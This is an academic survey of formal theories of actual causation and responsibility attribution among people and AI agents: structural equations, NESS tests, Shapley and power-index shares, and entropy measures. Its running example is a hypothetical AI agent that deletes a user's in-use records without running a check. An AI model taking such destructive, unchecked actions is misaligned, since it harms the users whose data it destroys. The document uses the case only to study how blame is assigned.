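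The model of the rock-throwers has variables for who throws (ST and BT), whose rock hits the bottle (SH and BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, so SH = ST. Billy's hits only if he throws and hers has not hit, so BH = BT ∧ ¬SH. The bottle shatters if either rock hits, so BS = SH ∨ BH. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold BH at 0 under AC2. The bottle would then survive if Suzy did not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would shatter the bottle even if he did not throw, whichever events we hold fixed.

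The nightly script has the same structure. Let A be 1 if the agent deletes the folder, S be 1 if the script deletes it, and T be 1 if someone has scheduled the script. The equations are

A = W ∧ (N ∨ C) ∧ (D ∨ U)

S = T ∧ ¬A

L = F ∧ (A ∨ S)

The script did not delete the folder, so we may hold S at 0. With S held at 0, read-only access would have saved the records, so the user's choice is a cause. The agent's and the developer's choices are also causes if the safeguards they omitted would have worked, but scheduling the script is not a cause.

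Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to take values they did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing, which led to strange results. For example, suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have made a difference if there had been poison. Under the modified version, the antidote did not cause the survival by itself, though it and the absence of poison form a joint cause. Similarly, if nobody tries to delete a folder, a confirmation prompt is not by itself a cause of the folder's survival.

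In the case of the two snipers, neither shot is a cause on its own, because the other would have killed the victim anyway. The two shots together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

The result also depends on which variables the model contains. If it had only the agent's deletion and the script's schedule, and either was enough for a loss, the two would play the same role, like the snipers. An investigator needs evidence of which came first, such as the times in a file log, and a model that can represent that order.

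A less obvious modeling choice arises if the check would have missed the problem. If the model treats this flaw in the check as part of the context, as above, the agent's failure to check did not contribute to the loss. But the model can also treat the flaw as an endogenous variable, N, that could have been different. Skipping the check then becomes part of a cause, because changing both N and C would have saved the records, while changing either alone would not. Whoever builds the model must decide whether skipping a safeguard is excusable when it would not have worked. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and says that we can only hope to show that a definition is useful.

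### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different way to fix the but-for test. He counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of existing conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome, which lawyers abbreviate to NESS. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) expresses this definition with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if, given those conditions, the outcome's own equation produces it whatever values the other variables take. A condition is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set whose conditions all held, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient alone. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes links it to the outcome.

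Each of the two snipers is a cause under this test, because each shot was sufficient. In the case of the nightly script, write access and the missing safeguards were together sufficient for the agent's deletion, and that deletion was sufficient for the loss, whether or not the script was waiting to run.

Braham and van Hees use this test for their causal condition, but Beckers (2023) points out in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that their game-theoretic version identifies only direct causes. If two assassins both shoot and one bullet arrives first, this version cannot distinguish between the assassins, because the difference between them is not in their strategies.

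Allowing chains creates another problem. Suppose the user grants read-only access, the agent leaves the folder alone, and the script deletes it at midnight. Read-only access is a NESS cause of the agent's inaction, which is a NESS cause of the script's deletion, which is a NESS cause of the loss. So the user caused the loss by granting read-only access, even though write access would have led to the same loss an hour sooner. Beckers finds the same problem in the bottle story. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her not throwing is a NESS cause of the breakage, a result he calls unacceptable.

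His counterfactual NESS definition requires a choice to be a NESS cause along some path, and adds that the party must have had an alternative that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. When the user granted read-only access, the path to the loss ran through the agent and then the script. Write access would have led to the loss through the agent alone, which is part of that path, so read-only access is not a cause. When the user granted write access, the path ran through the agent alone. Read-only access could have led to the loss only through the script, which is not on that path, so write access is a cause.

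Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition and Halpern's definition can also give different results. In an example that Beckers adapts from Halpern and Pearl, A loads B's gun, but B does not pull the trigger. C shoots the prisoner instead, and would not have fired if B had pulled the trigger. Loading B's gun played no part in the death, and it is not a cause under Beckers's definition. Under Halpern's, it is part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, while neither change alone would have saved him.

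| Choice and what followed | But-for | NESS | Counterfactual NESS | Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User grants write access; agent deletes before the script can | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone schedules the script; agent deletes first | No | No | No | No |
| User grants read-only access; script deletes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Someone schedules the script; script deletes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
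| A loads B's gun; B does not shoot, so C does | No | No | No | Part of a cause |

Beckers's verdict on the loaded gun seems closer to common sense. The case matters for software because agents often prepare commands that nobody runs. However, his definition and Halpern's agree in every version of the lost records case above, so an investigator does not have to choose between them there.

### Parties that react to each other

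When agents act over many steps, later choices often respond to earlier ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies causation in a general model of several parties acting under uncertainty. At each step, each party receives an observation that may reveal only part of the world's state. The party updates its information state, which contains whatever it bases its decisions on, and chooses an action according to its policy. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions.

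A model of this kind gives the probability of each next state, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if someone had acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite each random step as an equation with its own noise variable. The next state, for example, becomes a fixed function of the previous state, the actions and the noise. Once the noise is set, only one course of events is possible. To examine a different action, they substitute it for the original, keep the same noise and recalculate everything that follows. The other parties keep their policies, so they react to the change.

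Looking for the smallest but-for cause of a harm can give an odd result. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The smallest but-for cause therefore consists of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time. An AI agent that retries a deletion until it succeeds would produce the same result.

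In the other story, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and puts it in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

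Triantafyllou and colleagues draw one requirement from each story:

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the party would have had the same information state at that point in the alternative course of events. The assassin who leaves the water alone does so knowing that it is already poisoned, so that action is not eligible.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** No smaller combination of changed and fixed actions may be enough to avoid the outcome. Changing where the assassin puts the poison is enough by itself, so the bodyguard's action is not a cause.

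Their definition meets both requirements. It starts from a but-for cause, a set of actions without which the harm would not have happened, and sorts those actions into two groups. The actual cause consists of the actions for which the party had the same information in the actual and the alternative course of events. The remaining actions are only conditions under which the first group counts as the cause.

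The bodyguard's problem could easily arise with software. Suppose an agent can delete files with either of two tools. The developer adds a confirmation step to one, and the agent uses whichever has none. If the agent's choice of tool is held fixed, protecting that tool instead would have prevented the loss, so the developer's choice is a cause under Halpern's definition. It is not a cause under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, because the agent would have switched tools. This excuse fails if the developer could have protected both tools, because the developer's choice was then a but-for cause of the loss.

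### An experiment with a card game

To find out how often these problems occur, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a two-against-two version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prize cards. Each round reveals a prize card, every player plays a card from their hand, and the team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points. The two players under study chose their cards by fixed rules, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that the pair failed to win and searched for the actions that had caused this result.

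Even in simple games, the outcome had many causes. In one game with five cards each, the prizes appeared in descending order and every player always played the card that matched the prize, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Although the researchers considered only combinations of up to four actions, they found 19 combinations of causes and conditions that would each have turned the draw into a win.

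With six cards each, the pair made 12 choices per game. In most games, Halpern's definition included at least two ineligible choices in a cause, and the but-for test included at least three. Most games had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition, and in most games at least four of the causes failed the minimality requirement. Correcting such violations changed the two players' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of 50 to 112 percent, depending on how the researchers calculated the degrees.

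These figures show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, not only in stories invented as counterexamples. They cannot show that Halpern's definition is wrong, because they measure disagreement with requirements that the researchers themselves proposed. The researchers also knew every player's policy and all the noise values, and the games were small enough to search exhaustively. Investigators of a real incident rarely have these advantages.

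### The probability of having been a cause

In the deleted-records case without the script, an investigator who knows that the folder was in use can be certain that the user's choice was a but-for cause. The probability that the agent's choice was one is 0.95, and the probability that the developer's was one is 0.9, because those are the success rates of the safeguards they omitted. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability that all three choices were but-for causes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the probability that only the user's choice was one is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

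These are probabilities that a choice was a cause, and they don't measure how large a part it played. They are also correct only if whatever misled the agent would not have misled the user as well. The miss rate of 0.1 is an average over all folders in use, but the agent took this particular folder to be unused. The folder may have had a misleading name or no recent changes, and a person could easily have made the same mistake.

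Suppose that 20 percent of the folders in use look abandoned. Users miss the problem in 30 percent of these and in 5 percent of the others, for the same average of 10 percent. Suppose also that agents mistake 90 percent of the abandoned-looking folders for unused ones, but only 10 percent of the others. Then about 69 percent of the misjudged folders look abandoned, and users would miss the problem in about 22 percent of all the misjudged folders. The probability that the developer's choice was a but-for cause therefore falls from 0.9 to about 0.78. The 0.95 figure for the check needs the same kind of correction if the check relies on the signs that misled the agent.

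More data could in principle correct for this, but another difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. In the deleted-records case, deleting a folder in use without any safeguards always destroys the records, so the miss rates translate directly into probabilities of causation. Language models, however, often act differently on the same input. Suppose an agent deletes a certain folder in 50 of 100 runs when the instruction is vague, and in 30 of 100 when it is clear. If the agent deletes the folder on one occasion after a vague instruction, these rates don't establish whether a clear instruction would have saved it that time.

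The answer depends on how the randomness in a run would carry over if the instruction were changed. Suppose each run draws a random number between 0 and 1, and with the vague instruction, the agent deletes the folder if the number is below 0.5.

- If the agent with the clear instruction deletes when the same number is below 0.3, a clear instruction would have saved the folder in 40 percent of the runs that ended in deletion.
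- If it deletes when the same number is above 0.7, a clear instruction would have saved the folder in all of them.
- If it uses a new number, unrelated to the old one, a clear instruction would have saved the folder in 70 percent.

All three models predict 50 deletions with the vague instruction and 30 with the clear one. More runs cannot show which model is correct, because no single run has both instructions. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals have this problem, and that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causation. They adopt a Gumbel-Max model, in which an outcome can switch to an alternative only if the new action makes that alternative more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. In the example this gives 40 percent, because a run that spared the folder under the vague instruction must also spare it under the clear one.

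### Models that leave room for chance

Noise variables represent chance as hidden facts, such as whether a check would have missed the problem. Some researchers doubt that such facts always exist, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes the long dispute. Pearl assumes that adding enough unobserved variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic. The statistician Philip Dawid replies that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless.

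Beckers agrees with Dawid about the variables but thinks that counterfactuals still have definite probabilities. If a model includes every cause of its variables and some chance remains, nothing else can link what happened under one choice to what would have happened under another, so the two must be independent. For the vague instruction, this gives a probability of 70 percent, the same as with a new random number. Beckers proves that his account is equivalent to one that Galhotra and Halpern published in 2024.

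He also argues that computer programs, including AI systems, are among the few things people can model completely, because people made them. That seems to favor 70 percent over 40 for an AI agent. But software usually draws its randomness from a stored starting number, or seed. If the seed belongs in the model, no chance is left, and the answer depends on how the program turns seeds into actions.

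Another approach doesn't use probabilities. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation permit several values, so that the same causes can have different effects. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses such models to define actual causes. He considers a patient who does not recover after one of two treatments. Experiments show that a patient can recover, or fail to, after either treatment. These results fit a model in which the choice of treatment influences recovery and one in which it doesn't equally well. The models differ only on whether this patient might have recovered with the other treatment, which no experiment can reveal.

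Under the new definition, one event is an actual cause of another if the second might have turned out differently without the first, in the model or in a suitable simplification of it. A simplification replaces some causal links with chance. In the rock-throwing example, if we replace the link between Billy's rock and the bottle, the bottle shatters when Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. It might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because no suitable simplification makes the shattering depend on it.

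In the case of the deleted records, this approach counts all three parties' choices as causes without needing miss rates, because a check or a confirmation might have worked. The drawback is that omitting a safeguard counts as a cause even if the safeguard works only once in a million runs. Beckers plans a version with probabilities. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects, separately, that it is unclear how his models could represent important features of situations that change as one action follows another. It instead uses the situation calculus, a logical language that describes a world through the sequence of actions performed in it.

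### Causing a harm and being able to prevent it

Two groups of researchers have combined definitions of causation with logics of choice. *Causal Agency and Responsibility* (Baltag, Canavotto and Smets, 2021) adds types of action to stit logic, along with a record of which types oppose each other, so that the but-for and NESS tests can be expressed as stit operators.

Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, use a version of the situation calculus in which all parties move at once at each step. They find causes by working backward. The direct cause is the set of simultaneous moves that made the outcome true, if it then stayed true. Earlier moves are causes if they made a later cause possible or allowed it to have its effect. They remove irrelevant moves by replacing them with a "wait"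 move that does nothing, and keep only a smallest set that is still sufficient. A party is causally responsible if one of its moves is in the resulting chain. This handles pre-emption, because if two people throw rocks at a bottle, a rock that arrives after the bottle has broken is never part of a chain.

They compare this with passive responsibility based on strategies. In their example, the outcome examined is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it at the next step, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

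| Party | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The waiter's move was a cause, but the waiter could not have prevented the attempt. The guard could have prevented it but did not cause it, so neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Only the killers have both kinds, and combining the two fits ordinary judgment better than using either alone.

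The guard is not a cause because Karimian and colleagues do not count doing nothing as one. This rule also affects the case of the deleted records, where two of the three choices look like omissions. The AI agent is still causally responsible because it deleted the records, and so is the user, who made the deletion possible by granting write access. Whether the developer is causally responsible depends on the default setting for confirmation. If confirmation is off by default, leaving it off is not a cause. If it is on by default and the developer turned it off, turning it off is part of the causal chain. Structural models do not make this distinction because they treat both values of a setting alike. It would be odd, though, for a developer's causal responsibility to depend on a default that the developer may have chosen.

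Karimian and colleagues assume that everyone can observe the whole state of the game and all past moves. They leave out the parties' knowledge and intentions, and do not settle how to divide responsibility within a group such as the two killers.

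## How much each party is responsible

A definition of actual cause sorts choices into causes and non-causes. An engineer may also want to know which missing safeguard mattered most, and a customer may want to know how much to claim from each party. Researchers have proposed two ways to measure responsibility. A degree of responsibility rates one party's choice from 0 to 1, and the degrees of several parties need not add up to a fixed total. A share is one party's part of a fixed total, so it can grow only if another party's share shrinks.

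### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), rate a choice's responsibility for an outcome by how close the outcome came to depending on that choice. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the choice. The degree is 0 if the choice was not a cause.

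Suppose that eleven people vote and one candidate wins 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one voter's choice was decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(5+1), or 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so those six voters each have a degree of 1 and the five who voted for the loser have 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one, although both elect the same person.

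In the story of the two rock-throwers, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of ½, because whether the bottle breaks would depend on her throw only after one change, that Billy did not throw. Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's degree depends on how the story is modeled. If the model allows a situation in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and Billy's rock still misses, then no change is needed and her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that one may want to exclude this situation, since Billy's aim is supposed to be perfect.

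In the deleted-records case, if the folder was in use and both omitted safeguards would have worked, any one of the three parties could have saved the records alone. k is then 0 for the developer, the user and the AI agent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of 3. If a nightly script would have deleted the folder anyway, each degree falls to ½, provided that the model rules out the possibility that a scheduled script fails to run.

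If the check would have missed the problem, the agent's degree is 0, or ½ if the model includes the flaw in the check as something that could have been different. The degree therefore measures how far other facts made a choice redundant, not how much the choice raised the risk, so a party that removed a weak safeguard and one that removed a strong one can both score 1. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern average the degrees over the situations a party thought possible and call the result the degree of blame.

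### Parties that act more than once

An AI agent may contribute several actions to one cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe how to extend the degree of responsibility to this case. For each cause, they divide the number of the party's actions in it by the total number of actions in the cause and in the conditions under which it counts as a cause. The party's degree of responsibility is the largest of these fractions.

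This method gives an odd result for the assassin who poisons the water at the first chance and would have done so at the second if necessary. Two actions would have to change to save the victim, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is ½, whereas an assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. Similarly, an AI agent that would have retried a failed deletion nine times has a degree of 1/10, so a more persistent agent appears less responsible.

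Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving a party's own actions out of the count when they appear only among the conditions. Both assassins then have a degree of 1. The old method also uses only one cause per party, however many the party took part in, so they replace the largest fraction with a weighted average over all causes:

degree = Σ b·(m/k) / Σ b

For each cause, m is the number of the party's actions in it, k is the corrected count of actions in the cause and its conditions, and b is a weight. The average includes causes where m is 0 because the party took no part.

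If both safeguards would have worked on the deleted folder, there are three causes with one action each. With equal weights, every party's degree of responsibility is now 1/3 instead of 1. The degrees add up to 1 here, but Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that they need not. The analyst also has to choose the weights, and can count each cause once, count it again for every alternative action that would have helped, or weight it by how much better the result would have been. In one drawn game from their card experiment, most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other as the weights included more of this information.

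### Shares and the Shapley value

Researchers usually divide a fixed total using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. The calculation starts with every party taking its safe option. The parties then switch, one at a time, to what they actually did. Each switch may raise the risk of harm, by an amount that depends on who has already switched. A party's Shapley value is the average amount its switch adds to the risk across all possible orders. The increases in any one order add up to the whole rise in risk, so the averages do too.

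In the deleted-records case, the user's safe option is to give read-only access, the agent's is to run a check, and the developer's is to turn confirmation on. The risk stays at 0 until the user switches away from read-only access, and it ends at 0.2.

| Order of switching | User adds | Agent adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, agent, developer | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| User, developer, agent | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
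| Agent, user, developer | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Agent, developer, user | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, user, agent | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Developer, agent, user | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.0665 | 0.0615 |

The user's share is 36 percent, the agent's 33 percent and the developer's 31 percent. These shares do not depend on the order in which the parties acted. The developer acted first, then the user, then the agent, and in that order alone the agent adds 0.19 of the 0.2 increase in risk. An investigator who followed the trace and noted how much each step raised the risk would therefore assign 95 percent of the responsibility to the party that acted last.

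Mu and Najib use the Shapley value in this way. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib assign this unavoidable part to neither car and divide the remaining 0.88 into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a share of 0.

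The first car's share is larger because its brakes were better. That makes sense if nobody could control the state of the brakes, but less sense if somebody chose them. Suppose the developer in the deleted-records case had designed such a poor confirmation message that users missed half the problems instead of a tenth. Leaving confirmation off would then have made less difference, and the developer's share would fall from 31 percent to 17 percent. To avoid rewarding bad design, the model has to include the quality of the message among the developer's choices.

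According to Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assign blameworthiness to groups, relative to beliefs about the possible outcomes, and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

### The choice of a safe alternative

The shares above depend on what each party would have done instead. Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside the group under examination does whatever makes the harm least likely. This rule produces the safe options used above only because the case lists two options for each party. The next table shows how the shares change when one safe option is changed at a time.

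| Changed safe option | User | Agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 (36%) | 0.0665 (33%) | 0.0615 (31%) |
| Agent leaves the folder alone instead of checking it | 0.07 (35%) | 0.07 (35%) | 0.06 (30%) |
| User grants write access but makes a backup that works nine times in ten | 0.0648 (32%) | 0.0703 (35%) | 0.0648 (32%) |
| User has no alternative to write access | 0 | 0.1045 (53%) | 0.0945 (47%) |

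With the backup as the alternative, the user's share falls from the largest to tied for the smallest. In the last row, it is zero. That row is plausible because the user wanted the agent to free up storage, and an agent with read-only access cannot delete anything. Someone who thinks the user should have given the job to a person will prefer the first row, and someone who thinks delegating it was reasonable will prefer the third or fourth. The choice depends on which options were reasonable, which cannot be settled by arithmetic. The same question arises for passive responsibility, but there the answer determines whether a party is responsible at all, while here it changes the percentages.

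### Groups that could have prevented the harm

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) also uses the Shapley value, but it gives each group of parties a value of 1 if the group could have avoided the outcome and 0 if it could not. With these values, the Shapley value is a power index, which political scientists use to measure how often a voter's support decides an election.

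Their running example is a coin game in which the bad outcome is that two coins show different sides. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In one mode, players 2 and 3 each pick a side without seeing the other's choice. In the other, a random toss sets one coin, and player 3 sees it before setting the other. Players 1 and 3 together can guarantee a match, and so can players 2 and 3, but no one can do it alone. If we adapt Chockler and Halpern's method and divide 1 by the size of the smallest successful group a player belongs to, all three players get 1/2. The power index gives players 1 and 2 1/6 each and player 3 2/3, because every successful group includes player 3.

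Baier and colleagues apply the index to three kinds of responsibility. Forward responsibility depends on who could have guaranteed safety from the start. Strategic backward responsibility depends on who could have guaranteed it at some point in the actual course of events, given what they knew. Causal backward responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm by acting differently, with the others' strategies and chance events held fixed. In the case of the deleted records, only the user could ever have guaranteed safety, so the user's forward and strategic backward shares are both 1 and the others' are 0.

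The causal shares depend on luck. If the folder is in use and chance has already determined whether each safeguard would work, there are four possibilities.

| Safeguards that would have worked | Probability | User | Agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and confirmation | 0.855 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Check only | 0.095 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Confirmation only | 0.045 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
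| Average | | 0.36 | 0.3325 | 0.3075 |

The averages equal the 36, 33 and 31 percent from the earlier calculation. The shares of risk are therefore the causal shares an investigator should expect before finding out whether the safeguards would have worked. If the investigator later establishes that the check would have failed, but still does not know whether confirmation would have worked, they should revise the shares to 55 percent for the user, 45 percent for the developer and nothing for the agent.

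Causal shares also depend on how parties respond to one another. Baier and colleagues imagine three accident victims, each needing one helper, and four bystanders who arrive in turn. Only the first helps, so not all the victims are saved. If no bystander's behavior depends on another's, the last three each have a 1/3 share. But if the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

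Baier and colleagues, unlike Halpern, treat Suzy and Billy as equally responsible for the broken bottle. Halpern's definition distinguishes between the two by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Baier and colleagues object that nobody chose this fact. They compare the pair to two assassins who fire at the same moment, where few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. That is a good reason to blame both assassins for what they attempted, but a weaker reason to say that both caused the death. An engineer who wants to know which of two programs deleted a file needs Halpern's distinction.

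The Banzhaf index, another power index, averages what a party adds over all groups of the other parties, while the Shapley value averages it over all orders of the parties. On the risk of 0.2, the Banzhaf index gives the user 0.058, the agent 0.052 and the developer 0.047. The ranking is the same as with the Shapley value, but the numbers add up to only 0.157. Scaling them up to divide the whole 0.2 gives shares of about 37, 33 and 30 percent. In this case, the choice of index matters much less than the choice of safe alternatives.

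### Three measures in a repeated game

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) measures three types of responsibility in three ways. The types come from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023). As in stit logic, a party is actively responsible if it guaranteed an avoidable outcome. Passive responsibility here means that the party could have avoided the outcome, given what the others did. A party is contributively responsible if it was a necessary member of a group whose actions were enough for the outcome, which is a version of the NESS test. Parker and colleagues added this type to cover outcomes with more causes than necessary. When three people push a car that two could have moved, nobody is actively or passively responsible, but everyone is contributively responsible.

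*Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024), a longer version, gives the formulas. To measure a party's active responsibility, Mu and Oren take all the histories that end in the outcome and calculate the share that contain the party's actual actions. The proportional measure counts histories, and the probabilistic measure weights each by its probability.

In the deleted-records case, nine of the 64 histories end in a loss. All nine include write access, six include a skipped check and six have confirmation turned off. The proportional measure is therefore 1 for the user and 2/3 for both the agent and the developer. If every party takes each of its options half the time, the probabilistic measure is 1 for the user, 0.95 for the agent and 0.91 for the developer. The probabilistic measure seems better here because the proportional measure counts histories, which gives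 a rare failure of the check the same weight as its usual success.

Mu and Oren's third measure uses entropy, which describes how fast the number of possible histories grows as they get longer. For a set with Lₙ histories of length n, the entropy is the limit of log₂(1 + Lₙ)/n as n grows. They introduce it because probabilities become uninformative over long runs. If a condition has an even chance of holding at each step, the probability that it holds at every step approaches 0 as the run gets longer. The probability that it holds at least once in every 100 steps also approaches 0, although this requirement is far easier to meet. In their example, the entropy is about 1 for the first requirement and 1.99 for the second, out of a maximum of 2.

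The example used to compare the measures is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's results for three outcomes over t rounds. Players defect a quarter of the time for active responsibility and half the time for the other two types.

| Type | Outcome | Proportion | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
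| Active | The second player cooperates at least once | 1/2 | 1/4 | Rises from 0.63 toward 1 |
| Passive | Both cooperate in the same round at least once | 1/3 | 1/3 | Rises from 0.5 toward 1 |
| Contributive | The players' choices match in every round | 1/2ᵗ | 1/2ᵗ | 1/(2t) |

After ten rounds, the first player's contributive responsibility is 1/1,024 when measured by proportion or probability, and 1/20 when measured by entropy. Mu and Oren prefer the slower decline under entropy. They conclude that different measures suit different purposes and plan to study how the measures relate to the Shapley value.

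A more serious problem appears in the first row of the table. All three measures make the first player partly responsible for whether the second player cooperates, although the first player has no influence on it. The value of 1/4 is just how often the first player defects. An agent's score can also depend on how often it acts a certain way when it did contribute to the outcome. Suppose an agent checks folders in 99 of 100 runs but skips the check on the run that destroys the records. Its active responsibility by the probabilistic measure is about 0.17, compared with 0.95 for an agent that checks half the time. Someone choosing between the two agents should care about that difference, but when the records were destroyed, both agents had skipped the check, with the same effect.

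### People who review an AI system's decisions

Qi and colleagues reject Shapley values for human-AI teams because a party that contributes more to a task may receive more blame. Whether this objection applies depends on what the calculation divides. In the calculations above, a party's contribution is the risk it adds, so an agent that did nearly all the work but took every precaution would have a share of 0. If the calculation divides a team's errors instead, a system that handles 98 of every 100 cases will probably receive most of the blame, even if it is more careful than the people.

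One proposal is to compare a policy with a reference policy, such as leaving every decision to people. The policy is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than the reference policy would, but the blame is reduced if it saves money or effort. The proposal also covers individual errors made when a system decides cases it is confident about and asks a person to review the rest. Who is responsible for an error depends on whether the system asked for a review. The table shows the results of a test of this approach on chest X-rays for pneumonia.

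| Would a person alone have made the error? | Did the system ask for review? | Who is responsible | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 83 |
| No | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 73 |

Qi and colleagues thus hold the AI system and the designer responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including 83 where asking for help would not have changed the result. They accept this because they judge the system by whether it met a standard of conduct, that it should always consider asking for help, rather than by its effect on the outcome. This is a defensible way to judge conduct, but it drops the causal condition that the other measures share. Excluding the 83 errors would leave the AI system and the designer responsible for 73.

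In the test, a stronger image model stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI system, so the counts illustrate the method but are not evidence about hospitals. In another test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The combined grades agreed with the reference grades at 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Qi and colleagues took the shortfall of 0.522 as the degree of blameworthiness. But their own definition requires a comparison with another policy, such as grading by two people, rather than with perfect agreement.

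Under Qi and colleagues' rule, the agent and the developer are responsible for the deleted records because nobody asked the user to confirm the deletion, even if the user would have approved it. Their scheme covers only reviewing, so it ignores the user's decision to grant write access and assigns the user no responsibility, even though the user has the largest Shapley share. They also leave sequences of decisions to future work, although most tasks for AI agents are such sequences.

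### Whether responsibility is a fixed total

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, while Baier and colleagues' values add up to 1 whenever the parties could have avoided the harm. This difference reflects a philosophical dispute about whether people become less responsible for a harm when others share in it.

Suppose that the developer in the deleted-records case is really two companies, one that makes the model and one that makes the application, and that either could have switched confirmation on. The risk is still 0.2, but the Shapley value now gives each company 23 percent, while the user's share falls from 36 percent to 28 and the agent's from 33 to 26. The user's action, knowledge and alternatives are the same as before. Only the organization of someone else's business has changed, and that seems no reason to consider the user less blameworthy. A murderer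 does not become half as guilty by recruiting an accomplice, and if blame is not a fixed quantity, there is no reason to expect that he would.

Defenders of a fixed total can reply that responsibility should be in proportion to the harm. If the three parties who lost the customer's records together each have a degree of responsibility of 1, their total is three times that of an engineer who deletes the records alone, although the harm is the same. With a thousand programmers who could each have fixed a shared piece of code, the total would be a thousand times as large. Most people would also say that each of the thousand is less responsible than someone who acted alone.

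This reply is convincing for compensation. Records worth $10,000 do not become more valuable when more people help to lose them, so there must be a limit on what the parties owe in total. The reply is weaker for blame, because the thousand programmers usually have excuses that do not depend on a fixed total. Each may reasonably have expected someone else to fix the code, or may not have known about the fault. If they all knew about it, knew that nobody else would act and could have fixed it in a minute, their number no longer seems much of an excuse.

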